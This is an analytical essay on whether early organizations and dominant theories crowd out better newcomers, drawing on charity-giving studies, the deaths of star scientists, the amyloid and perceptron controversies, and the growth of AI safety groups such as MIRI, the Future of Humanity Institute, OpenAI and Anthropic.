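In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) tested whether people have a fixed budget for giving, using 327 tornadoes that killed people in the United States between 2002 and 2017. Tornadoes are unpredictable and damage a small area, so they give people elsewhere in the state a sudden reason to donate without causing them losses. Deryugina and Marx used tax records from about 27,000 ZIP codes to compare giving in years with and without a deadly tornado in the state.

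Each death raised total donations by an estimated $2.2 million among people in the same state who lived more than 20 miles from the tornado's path. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than $4 million. If these people had fixed budgets for giving, their total donations would not have changed.

Deryugina and Marx also looked at charities based in the places where the extra money came from. Donations to these charities did not fall significantly, and an earlier version of their paper ruled out a substitution rate above 16 percent. But they could not check charities in other states. If someone in Missouri gave to tornado victims and cancelled a gift to a research group in California, the data on local charities would not have shown the loss.

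The records cover only people who itemize deductions on their tax returns. These people make up about 30 percent of households but give roughly 84 percent of the money individuals donate. They are richer than average, so they are a better guide to AI safety's supporters than the general public is.

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses records from the Charities Aid Foundation that show the date and recipient of each donation. The foundation is a British organization that offers accounts from which people can give to any charity they like. The records cover 4.5 million donations by more than 100,000 donors to over 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. In that period the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money for 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals.

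In the first five weeks after an appeal, weekly donations to the committee and its members were nearly five times their usual level. Donations to all other charities rose too, by about 10 percent, then fell below normal for several weeks. Over 20 weeks, the gain and the loss cancelled out. The data ruled out a fall of 4.5 percent over that period, which is what other charities would have seen if all the disaster money had come from them. Total giving rose by almost 7 percent. The published version of the paper, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022), reported the same pattern.

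Account holders had already set this money aside for charity and could not take it back, so a large gift to disaster relief might have left less for other causes much later. Scharf and colleagues found no sign of this when they extended the period beyond 20 weeks. They also found that other charities gained in the weeks after two annual British telethons, and this time did not lose the money later.

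Health charities, at least, did worse than the average, with donations about 5 percent lower over the 20 weeks after a disaster appeal. Scharf and colleagues also concluded from a model of donors' motives that gifts to different charities are partial substitutes, meaning that the satisfaction of giving to one reduces the wish to give to another. In their data, total giving rose enough to outweigh this effect. It might not after a smaller or less compelling appeal.

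It is also unclear why other charities gained at first. Sarah Smith suggested in a 2022 interview with the American Economic Association, *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question*, that the appeals reminded people to give in general. The 2017 paper had argued against this, because people who never gave to disaster relief did not give more to other charities either. If appeals do work as reminders, an early group's publicity could help others in its field, but this is weak evidence that it would.

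However, Deryugina and Marx note that many laboratory experiments find that an opportunity to give to one charity reduces gifts to others, and that field results are mixed. Donations have also remained a fairly constant share of US income over time. An appeal can therefore raise giving for months without changing how much people give over decades.

### Why donors may still pass over a newcomer

A disaster charity asks for money when the need is obvious. But a new organization usually has to explain why it deserves support when others already work on the problem, so it may struggle even if donors have money to spare.

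In a second version of Rose-Ackerman's model, donors dislike charities that spend a large share of their income on fundraising. Suppose an old charity spends $50,000 to raise $500,000, while a new one needs $50,000 to raise its first $100,000. The old charity spends 10 percent of its income this way and the new one 50 percent, even if their work is equally good. Donors who judge by this figure will choose the old charity, and their choice lowers its percentage further and raises the newcomer's. Donors may also assume that any new charity will have high costs. In that case, Rose-Ackerman concluded, people may stop founding charities even though there is plenty of money to raise.

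A worse incumbent could plausibly keep its donors this way, since the percentage is easy to find but is a poor measure of results. Giving donors more information therefore does not always help a better charity. Rose-Ackerman expected that a law requiring charities to publish their fundraising costs would do little to reduce excessive entry and might help a few large charities dominate.

Donors seem to respond to signs that somebody else has checked a charity. In *Crowding Out*, Andreoni and Payne (2013) studied more than 13,000 Canadian charities over up to 15 years. When a charity won a government grant, individuals' direct gifts to it rose, after allowing for the fall in its fundraising. Andreoni and Payne took this to mean that people who know little about a charity treat the grant as a sign of quality. This is evidence that donors follow endorsements, but it doesn't show that they would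 move to a more effective charity if they saw its results.

Endorsements matter most when a project has high start-up costs. Suppose a new research group needs $1 million to open, and each of five donors could give $200,000. If each expects the others to refuse, none will give, although all five would like the group to exist. Andreoni described how fundraisers deal with this by raising about 30 percent of the target from a handful of large donors before announcing a campaign. A government grant can serve the same purpose.

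Andreoni, Payne and Smith's study of British national lottery grants suggests that such early support can be valuable. Between 2002 and 2005, panels of citizens scored more than 5,000 applications for grants of over £60,000. The researchers compared the later incomes of winners and losers, including pairs with similar scores in which the lower-scoring charity had won. The grants did not simply replace other income. Charities with incomes below £1 million showed the strongest signs of attracting additional money, and the benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award.

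So a small organization may gain more from a first grant than the sum it receives, and lose more than that sum if it is rejected. But even these small charities were established enough to apply for a large grant, and most wanted to extend existing work, so the results may not apply to founders with an idea and no organization.

Few of these studies provide much evidence on how charities start and fail. In their American study, Andreoni and Payne kept only charities with at least three years of records, and dropped 3,950 that had reported fundraising costs in only one year. Dropping those 3,950 greatly affected their results. Both rules probably removed many young charities and many that closed quickly. Scharf and colleagues grouped nearly all charities outside disaster relief together, so a fall in gifts to new charities could have gone unnoticed if older ones gained. The newest charities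 could therefore have lost money even if charities in general did not.

### When a few funders compare proposals

AI safety depends on a few large funders much more than these charities do. Someone who sees a disaster appeal on television can give £50 and spend less on restaurants, but a foundation's money is already meant for charity, so a grant to one group reduces what it can give to others, now or later.

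Suppose a foundation has $10 million for AI safety this year and already gives $1 million to each of ten groups. An eleventh group can get the same amount only if the foundation drops one of the ten, cuts several grants or increases its budget. If it increases the budget by spending its endowment faster, it will have less for future grants. This resembles the time-shifting that Scharf and colleagues saw among other charities, except that the drop in giving may come years later. The foundation could also increase its AI safety budget by taking money from another cause.

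The laboratory experiments may therefore be a better guide than the tornado evidence. They typically offer people two or three charities at once, which is closer to how a programme officer compares proposals than to how a family responds to a disaster on the news. This suggests that AI safety groups compete for money more directly than disaster charities do, at least when they apply to the same funder.

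But charities can compete directly without harmful crowding out. A funder that compares proposals can move money from a weak incumbent to a strong newcomer in a single decision, which thousands of small donors cannot easily do. In the earlier example with six charities, the newcomer had to be two and a half times as effective to justify its mailings. If writing a proposal costs little, a newcomer needs to be only slightly better than the group it replaces. That advantage disappears if the funder cannot tell which group is better and has to rely on reputation.

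Large funders also respond differently from small ones when an incumbent finds money elsewhere. In the Canadian data, foundations and other charities reduced their support when a charity received a government grant, while individuals gave more. This drop accounted for about a third of the total crowding out. Andreoni and Payne thought these institutions were better informed than individuals and could see that their money would now make less difference. The researchers described the drop as a potential loss to the charitable sector. But a foundation that gives less to one group can give more to another, and the study did not track where the money went.

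This may be good news for newcomers in AI safety. If a government institute or a company starts funding an established group's work, a foundation that notices may withdraw its own support and have money for another group. Whether the newcomer gets it depends on how much the foundation values the older group, how soon it expects to run out of good proposals, and whether anyone has told the newcomer to apply.

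A large funder can also solve the start-up problem alone by paying the full $1 million to open a research group, without waiting for four other donors. If it refuses, the founders must persuade several smaller donors to act together, and those donors may read the refusal as a bad sign. A large funder can therefore make entry either easier or much harder than it is for an ordinary charity.

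## Do eminent scientists and dominant theories keep better ideas out?

An early group can also keep its position because people in the field defer to it. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win mainly because their opponents die and a younger generation grows up familiar with the new truths. Researchers who tested this found little sign that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory. But most research takes place within an accepted theory, where no single result settles a dispute and a famous scientist's views may have more influence.

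### What happened when star scientists died

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's idea on this kind of everyday research. They identified 12,935 elite American life scientists by their grants, citations, patents, prizes and academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Those 452 had published an average of 138 papers each and received an average of $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

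The researchers defined each star's field without using citations or collaborations, since a death might change both. They took the papers from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, a position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, they retrieved the related articles listed by PubMed, a government index that matches papers by keywords, titles and abstracts. Each list counted as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers. One was about how yeast forms spores, and PubMed listed 72 articles related to it. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total.

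A subfield can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to a death, so each one needed a comparison. The researchers looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was a star of similar age who was still alive. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C. In total, the matching produced 31,142 comparison subfields. The estimated effect of a death is the change in the dead star's subfields minus the change in the comparison subfields over the same years. Before the deaths, the two groups had followed similar trends.

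After a star scientist died, papers by the star's past collaborators fell by 20.7 percent and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, not counting the star's own papers. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the extra papers by non-collaborators made up for the collaborators' decline.

The increase was largest among papers that later became influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1 percent of the medical literature rose by about 38 percent, with a plausible range of 17 to 61 percent. The number in the next 4 percent rose by 26 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research and on ideas from outside the subfield.

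This is unusually direct evidence of crowding out, because it shows entrants who stayed away while an incumbent was present and did well, at least by citations, once the incumbent was gone. But the effect on any one subfield was small. Non-collaborators published about 3.3 papers a year in the average subfield, so an increase of 8.6 percent is roughly one more paper every three and a half years. They had written almost nine-tenths of the papers by people other than the star while the star was alive, so the stars were far from closing their fields to outsiders.

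### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few of these stars were in a position to keep rivals out by rejecting their papers and grant applications. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging someone so eminent was enough to deter outsiders. Papers by non-collaborators rose 13 percent after the death of a star with above-median citations, but only 4 percent after the death of a less-cited one.

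The star's colleagues may also have mattered. For the more-cited stars, the researchers compared subfields above the median with those below it on six possible barriers.

| Possible barrier | Growth in outsiders' papers where it was low | Growth where it was high |
|---|---|---|
| Articles are very similar in subject | 22% | 7% |
| Articles cite others in the subfield relatively often | 17% | 10% |
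| Authors form a close-knit group | 14% | 7% |
| Star's collaborators write editorials, a sign that they edit journals | 16% | 9% |
| Star's collaborators sit on grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Star's collaborators hold much of the grant money | 19% | 9% |

All six comparisons differ in the same direction, but the evidence for each is weak. The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, and the 8 percent fall comes from a small group of subfields and has a wide margin of error. Close-knit subfields may also differ from loose ones in other ways that affect entry.

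If deference is the main barrier, the founder of an early AI safety group could deter newcomers without opposing anyone. Something similar happened when people dropped careers projects because they thought 80,000 Hours had the subject covered.

The study can't show that science as a whole was worse off while the stars were alive. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows what those other subfields lost. The study also captures only the end of each star's career. The largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, and the same person may have done far more good in earlier decades than harm in the last few years. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping could help a young field by giving it shared methods, and that the chance to lead a field may persuade people to take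 the risk of starting one. The abstract of an earlier working paper said that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but the published abstract leaves this out.

Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for the older ones. The results therefore also don't fit the image of old scientists who refuse to give up their influence. Azoulay and colleagues warn that insiders are more likely to take over a field when its research needs expensive equipment. That could apply to AI safety research that needs access to the largest models.

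### When a field grows too large to notice new work

A field's classics can become hard to displace even if nobody defends them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers every year and measured the correlation between that ranking and the next year's, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The expected correlation rose from 0.25 when a subject produced 1,000 papers in a year to 0.74 when it produced 100,000.

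Citations also became more concentrated. In electrical engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The bottom half's share fell from 43.7 percent to a little over 20 percent. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer.

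Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Reviewers and readers with too much to read judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, so authors present their ideas as extensions of the classics. New ideas also compete with each other, and few hold people's attention long enough to spread. In small fields, papers that reached the most-cited 0.1 percent typically took about nine years. In the largest fields, papers got there in less than a year or not at all, which suggests that papers in those fields no longer became highly cited through gradual recognition.

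Some of the stability may be a statistical effect of higher citation counts. Chance will often reverse the order of two papers that average 10 and 12 citations a year, but almost never that of two that average 1,000 and 1,200. Rankings would therefore become steadier in a large field even if its readers were just as open to new work. Fields also tend to age as they grow. Chu and Evans still found an effect of size after allowing for the passage of time, but they say they cannot rule out other causes.

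A field can also keep advancing while its list of classics stays the same. In molecular biology, a 1976 paper describing a way to measure protein has been the most cited every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans acknowledge that few people would call the field stagnant. Biologists cite the paper because they use its method, and using it doesn't prevent anyone from testing a new theory.

AI safety is much closer to the small end of this range, so a good new paper should still be able to gradually gain recognition. If the pattern holds, early agendas will become harder to displace as more people join the field, even if the newcomers have better ideas.

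### Did the amyloid hypothesis starve its rivals?

In Alzheimer's research, critics blame a dominant theory for decades of lost progress. The brains of people with the disease contain clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid and tangles of another protein, tau. In 1992, John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the amyloid comes first and causes the rest of the damage. They had good genetic evidence. Rare mutations in the gene behind amyloid cause the disease in middle age, and people with Down's syndrome, who have an extra copy of that gene, usually develop the same brain changes.

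Drug companies spent much of the next 25 years trying to block or remove amyloid, and one large trial after another failed. In 2019 Sharon Begley, a journalist for the medical news site STAT, interviewed more than two dozen scientists who had other ideas. They said that supporters of the amyloid theory had kept them out of leading journals and conferences and denied them grants and jobs. They described more direct control than Azoulay and colleagues found among star scientists. But people whose applications fail often blame the reviewers, and interviews can't show how many of the rejected proposals deserved funding.

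The theory's supporters then got some of the results they had been waiting for. In 2022 the makers of lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid from the brain, reported a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, patients on a placebo got worse by an average of 1.66 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. Those on lecanemab got worse by 1.21 points, or 27 percent less. If decline is steady, the drug delayed it by about five months. Scans showed brain swelling in about one in eight patients on the drug and about one in 60 on the placebo. A second antibody, donanemab, also slowed decline in a large trial the next year, and US regulators approved both.

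These results make it hard to argue that the whole field was pursuing a wrong theory, but they do not show that amyloid research deserved so much of the money. Many doctors doubt that patients would notice a difference of 0.45 points, and a partly correct theory can still crowd out a better one.

The evidence for a better rival theory is also weak so far. Some researchers think that herpes viruses contribute to Alzheimer's, but in 2025 a team at Columbia University reported that the antiviral drug valacyclovir did not slow the disease in infected patients. The same year, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes drug that some hoped would help by reducing inflammation, had failed in two large trials. Both drugs were given to people who already had symptoms, so they might have worked if given earlier. Supporters of the amyloid theory defended their own failed trials in the same way,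 and they had the money to keep trying.

### Did one book cost neural networks a decade?

Neural networks were once out of favour in AI but later won out over the rival symbolic approach. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Symbolic researchers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt used US Navy funding to build a neural network called the perceptron. In 1969, two critics at MIT, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of such machines.

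Their results concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. Suppose a unit adds up its two weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold t, and we want a yes only when exactly one input is on. When both are off, the total is 0 and the output must be no, so t cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed t, since either input alone should produce a yes. But then the two weights together exceed 2t, and therefore t, so the unit also outputs yes when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this error. Adding a second layer solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a good method for training one.

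The usual story, retold on the Open University's website, is that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) ended the perceptron's generous funding. But Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main American groups had left the subject before the book appeared. One, at the Stanford Research Institute, switched to robotics when its money ran out in 1966. The other, led by Bernard Widrow, was applying its methods to antennas and telephone systems. Only Rosenblatt's group was left, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

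Rosenblatt had also run short of money before the book came out. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before its publication. Denicoff's office usually gave $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give millions but had chosen symbolic AI. American science funding grew more slowly from about 1965, and military funders increasingly wanted practical results.

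This does not clear Minsky and Papert, whose arguments had been circulating since the mid-1960s. They said that part of their motive was to stop people from wasting money and effort on neural networks. Many readers also took *Perceptrons* as a verdict on all neural networks, although it offered only an "intuitive judgement" that networks with several layers would lead nowhere. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, cited the lack of competing theories as evidence for their own. But a theory that has driven out its rivals will lack competitors whether or not it is right.

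Olazaran's later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), analysed how the accepted version of the debate came about. He attributed it to symbolic AI's rise and need for legitimacy, and noted that people rewrote the history once neural networks returned. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), Papert describes the standard account as a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale, in which he has been given a part.

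Research on neural networks continued in the 1970s, including work by Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States. Much of it moved into psychology and neuroscience, where the symbolic school had less influence. The clearest setback was to back-propagation, a training method that traces a network's error backwards through its layers to work out how to change each connection. Paul Werbos developed an early version in the 1970s but met resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in 1986, and interest in neural networks grew rapidly.

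Neural networks still took another quarter of a century to become the dominant approach. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) points out that many of the main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical at scale only in the 2010s, when enough data and suitable hardware were available. The most important hardware was the graphics processor, which companies had developed for video games. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *the perceptron controversy* argues that large neural networks would have been unaffordable 20 years earlier. They need many circuits working at once, while an ordinary computer of the time could run any program by reusing one small processor.

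So the critics probably delayed neural networks by about a decade, the time between Werbos's work and its rediscovery. Much of the remaining wait was for better computers. More researchers might have created demand for suitable chips sooner, but the chips that eventually made neural networks practical came from a different industry. Olazaran's history can't settle this because he treats technical superiority as something a controversy decides. He explains how Rosenblatt's side lost without judging whether its machines would have worked with more money.

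### Is AI research narrowing again?

Neural networks are now the dominant approach in AI. Klinger and colleagues studied AI papers in a large online archive to find out whether the success of deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, had reduced the variety of research. They used a statistical model to sort the papers into topics by the words they used, then calculated several measures of diversity.

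Such measures generally reflect how many topics there are, how evenly papers are spread among them and how different the topics are. The concentration index measures evenness by adding up the squares of the topics' percentage shares. Four topics with 25 percent of papers each score 2,500. If one grows to 70 percent and the others shrink to 10 percent each, the score rises to 5,200, although there are still four topics. Other measures also include how different the topics are, so a field split between neural networks and logic counts as more diverse than one split between two kinds of neural network.

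Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research. Company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, AI's social and ethical effects, and uses such as health care.

These findings are consistent with lock-in, but they would look much the same if researchers had recognized the best method. The paper appeared in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and the progress of neural networks since then has strengthened the second explanation. Klinger and colleagues also value diversity as insurance in case the field's main method turns out to have a serious flaw. That argument holds even if deep learning is the best approach available.

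In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers long neglected neural networks for reasons that later proved misguided, and that a loss of diversity in AI research today may be a sign of similar mistakes. They offer no new measurements. The comparison works only if some neglected method is as promising as neural networks turned out to be, and nobody can tell in advance which method that would be, if any.

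### How long the displacement lasted

In the life sciences, a star scientist's influence on outsiders could last for the rest of the star's career. After a star died, newcomers took about five years to make up for the papers that the star's collaborators no longer wrote. Recovery seems to have been slower where the star's colleagues still controlled grants and journals.

Neural networks were out of favour in AI for about 20 years, from the mid-1960s to 1986, and came back while their critics Minsky and Papert were still alive. The two renewed their criticism in 1988, but by then it had little effect. Researchers had a training method that worked, symbolic AI was struggling with speech and images, and parallel computers were becoming cheaper. The group that revived neural networks also had money from the Office of Naval Research, which had earlier funded Rosenblatt, at a time when few people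 expected much from the field.

For Alzheimer's research, the critics' account implies that the amyloid theory crowded out other ideas for about 25 years, beginning in the early 1990s. This eased when repeated failures weakened confidence in amyloid and Congress increased the NIH's Alzheimer's budget several-fold from the mid-2010s. The larger budget let funders support other ideas without abandoning amyloid, which remains a leading theory.

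All these periods are long by the standards of AI safety. In the ten-year example at the start, an early group did more harm than good if a successor was ready after two years and the group delayed it by more than three years. Back-propagation was delayed about three times that long.

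## Have newer AI safety organizations overtaken the first ones?

AI safety has existed long enough to test roughly whether its first organizations kept their lead. The oldest opened in 2000, but most groups now working in the field opened after 2020, when it began to attract a lot of money and people.

### How much of the field is new

The fullest public count of the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). In an earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese estimated that 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and another 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 he put the figures at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, though some of the increase is probably due to his searching more thoroughly for organizations.

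McAleese lists each organization's founding year and estimated staff, which together show how staff are divided between old and new groups. By his dates, the number of active technical groups rose from 5 in 2015 to 16 in 2020, 39 in 2022 and 66 in 2025.

| | Founded before 2020 | Founded in 2020 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Active technical groups | 11 | 55 |
| Technical staff | 114 | 490 |
| Non-technical groups | 18 | 27 |
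| Non-technical staff | 217 | 272 |

The newer groups employ 81 percent of the technical staff but only 56 percent of the non-technical staff. Of their 272 non-technical employees, 85 work for government bodies in London, Brussels and Washington. If those 85 are excluded, the older groups still employ slightly more than half of the non-technical staff. The newer groups have therefore overtaken the older ones much more clearly in research than in policy.

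No single employer dominates technical AI safety work. The largest, the UK AI Security Institute, has 50 technical staff, or 8 percent of the total. The concentration index for technical staff is about 320, the same as if they were split equally among 31 groups.

These numbers are rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told McAleese that the center had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that his list left out many Chinese groups. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought only about a quarter of them worked on relevant topics. But the older technical groups would need more than four times the staff McAleese counted to match the newer ones, so errors like these are unlikely to change the result for research.

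MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced ones, commissioned a fuller headcount in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*, by the contractor who compiled the headcount, gives no totals but describes some of the difficulties of counting. For example, one funder appeared in senior positions at four organizations and could easily have been counted as four people.

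### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now called alignment. MIRI's 2024 strategy update says that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities interested in catastrophic risks and clear thinking. It made its own research the priority in 2013.

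For its first few years the institute was almost the only organization working on the subject, but there is little sign that anyone else was ready to do the same work better. Few researchers took the problem seriously, and few donors would fund work on it.

The institute's reputation may still have delayed some funding. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique that advised against donating to the institute. Open Philanthropy, which he later led, made its first AI safety grant in 2015. A more persuasive first organization might have convinced him sooner, but he also disagreed with the arguments about the danger of AI, which any group would have had to defend.

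But MIRI helped start much of what came later, including things it now regrets. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, the first major investor in their company DeepMind, through a conference MIRI ran. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in artificial general intelligence and said he had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, the online forum where many alignment researchers first came across the subject. So MIRI seems to have helped its successors start sooner, although two of them, DeepMind and OpenAI, now build the kind of system it wants to stop.

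The case that MIRI held others back is stronger for the years after 2017, when it began a programme to find new foundations for AI that people could align. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory behind the work. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, but it kept most of the programme's work private, so later entrants could learn little from the result.

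Very few new groups took up MIRI's line of work after it retreated. McAleese lists three technical groups founded in 2020, nine in 2021 and 14 in 2022, but many of these would probably have started even if MIRI had not retreated, because language models were improving rapidly and more money was available. McAleese puts only three surviving groups, with eight staff in total, in agent foundations, the mathematical study of reasoning and decision-making that MIRI pioneered. One of them, CORAL, is led by Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI had supported. Either nobody had been waiting to do this work, or MIRI's pessimism discouraged those who might have done it.

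Some people who had worked at MIRI later influenced its successors. Buck Shlegeris helped build Redwood Research, and Evan Hubinger now leads a safety team at Anthropic. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and it referred applicants to Redwood if they did not suit MIRI's own unusual research.

Donors kept supporting MIRI after it announced in 2020 that its main programme had failed. Its income peaked at $25.6 million in 2021, according to figures collected by Longterm Wiki. Much of this came from two large gifts of cryptocurrency. There is no evidence that these donors would otherwise have funded other safety research.

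By early 2024 MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In its April newsletter it named public communication and policy change as its new top priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One staff member objected, in a footnote to the strategy update, that research was still what MIRI did best. MIRI (2025) now describes just two teams working towards a halt, one for communications and one for governance.

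MIRI, the field's first organization, was therefore late to public campaigning. McAleese lists it twice, as a technical group that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group that opened the same year (the table above counts it as old). PauseAI and ControlAI, which also campaign against building superintelligence, had started in 2023.

MIRI's name and history have given it some advantages over newer campaign groups. A book by Yudkowsky and Soares became a bestseller in September 2025, and a member of Congress held it up in the chamber the following January, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). But when MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025, it received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, short of its $6 million goal. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) criticized the advertising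 campaign MIRI launched in November 2026 for never defining superintelligence or explaining why it would be dangerous. Donors and supporters evidently do not give MIRI everything it asks for, so newer groups still have room to compete.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It studied threats to humanity's long-term future, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a much wider audience. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

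The Oxford institute's prestige did not prevent others from working on similar questions. Cambridge opened the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016, while the Oxford institute was still growing. The institute's staff also started several groups. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside the institute in 2018 and became independent in 2021. McAleese puts GovAI's staff at 40 and the institute's at 10. Owain Evans, another former researcher, leads Truthful AI, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded Aligned AI.

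In the life sciences, mostly outsiders moved into a field after its star scientist died. In this case, the people who benefited were insiders, and they had begun to leave well before the institute closed. This fits an institute that trained its successors much better than one that blocked them. The hiring freeze may have made successors more likely, because researchers who wanted to expand had to do so elsewhere. If Oxford had let the institute grow, GovAI might have remained one of its departments.

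### OpenAI and the company that split from it

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years, nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations it ever received, and Karnofsky joined its board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from influencing how OpenAI handled safety, because the laboratory already had wealthy backers. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its own technical advisers.

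One reading is that OpenAI absorbed money, people and trust that could have built something safer, and that any influence Open Philanthropy bought with its grant did not last. The grant came to $10 million a year, more than MIRI spent in all of 2020. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded that team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned.

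The other reading is that OpenAI trained its own competitors. Amodei led its research until the end of 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic, a rival they said would put more weight on safety. Christiano left soon afterwards to start the Alignment Research Center. Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead the disbanded team, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company had raised $3 billion and employed about 50 people by spring 2026, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*, but it had published little more than a 217-word statement of its aims.

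OpenAI did not keep Anthropic out of the field. Anthropic's founders learned to train large language models at OpenAI, and investors backed them partly because of what they had built there. McAleese estimates that Anthropic has 40 technical safety staff and OpenAI has 15, though outsiders can only guess at such numbers for large companies. These estimates don't show whether Anthropic is better for AI safety. It publishes more safety research than OpenAI, but it also competes to build the most capable models, and some people in the field think a second racing company increased the danger.

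If OpenAI crowded anything out, it was probably a kind of organization, a large safety group that trained no frontier models, rather than a particular rival. Someone might have used $30 million to build such a group in 2017. There is little sign that anyone able to run one was asking for the money, and Open Philanthropy was not short of funds. But several of the people best placed to lead one were working at OpenAI.

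OpenAI now funds some outside research. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the fund run by the UK institute, reasoning that no single organization can make advanced AI safe.

### Where the successful newcomers came from

Several later entrants have grown larger than any size McAleese lists for MIRI's research team or the Oxford institute. Their leaders' previous jobs give some evidence of who can enter the field.

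| Group | Founded | Staff in 2025 | Where its leaders came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2018 | 40 | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 | OpenAI |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | 10 | MIRI, among other places |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | 15 | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| METR | 2023 | 31 | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | 19 | MATS |
| PauseAI | 2023 | 20 | A Dutch software company |
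| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 | A recruitment software company and DeepMind |

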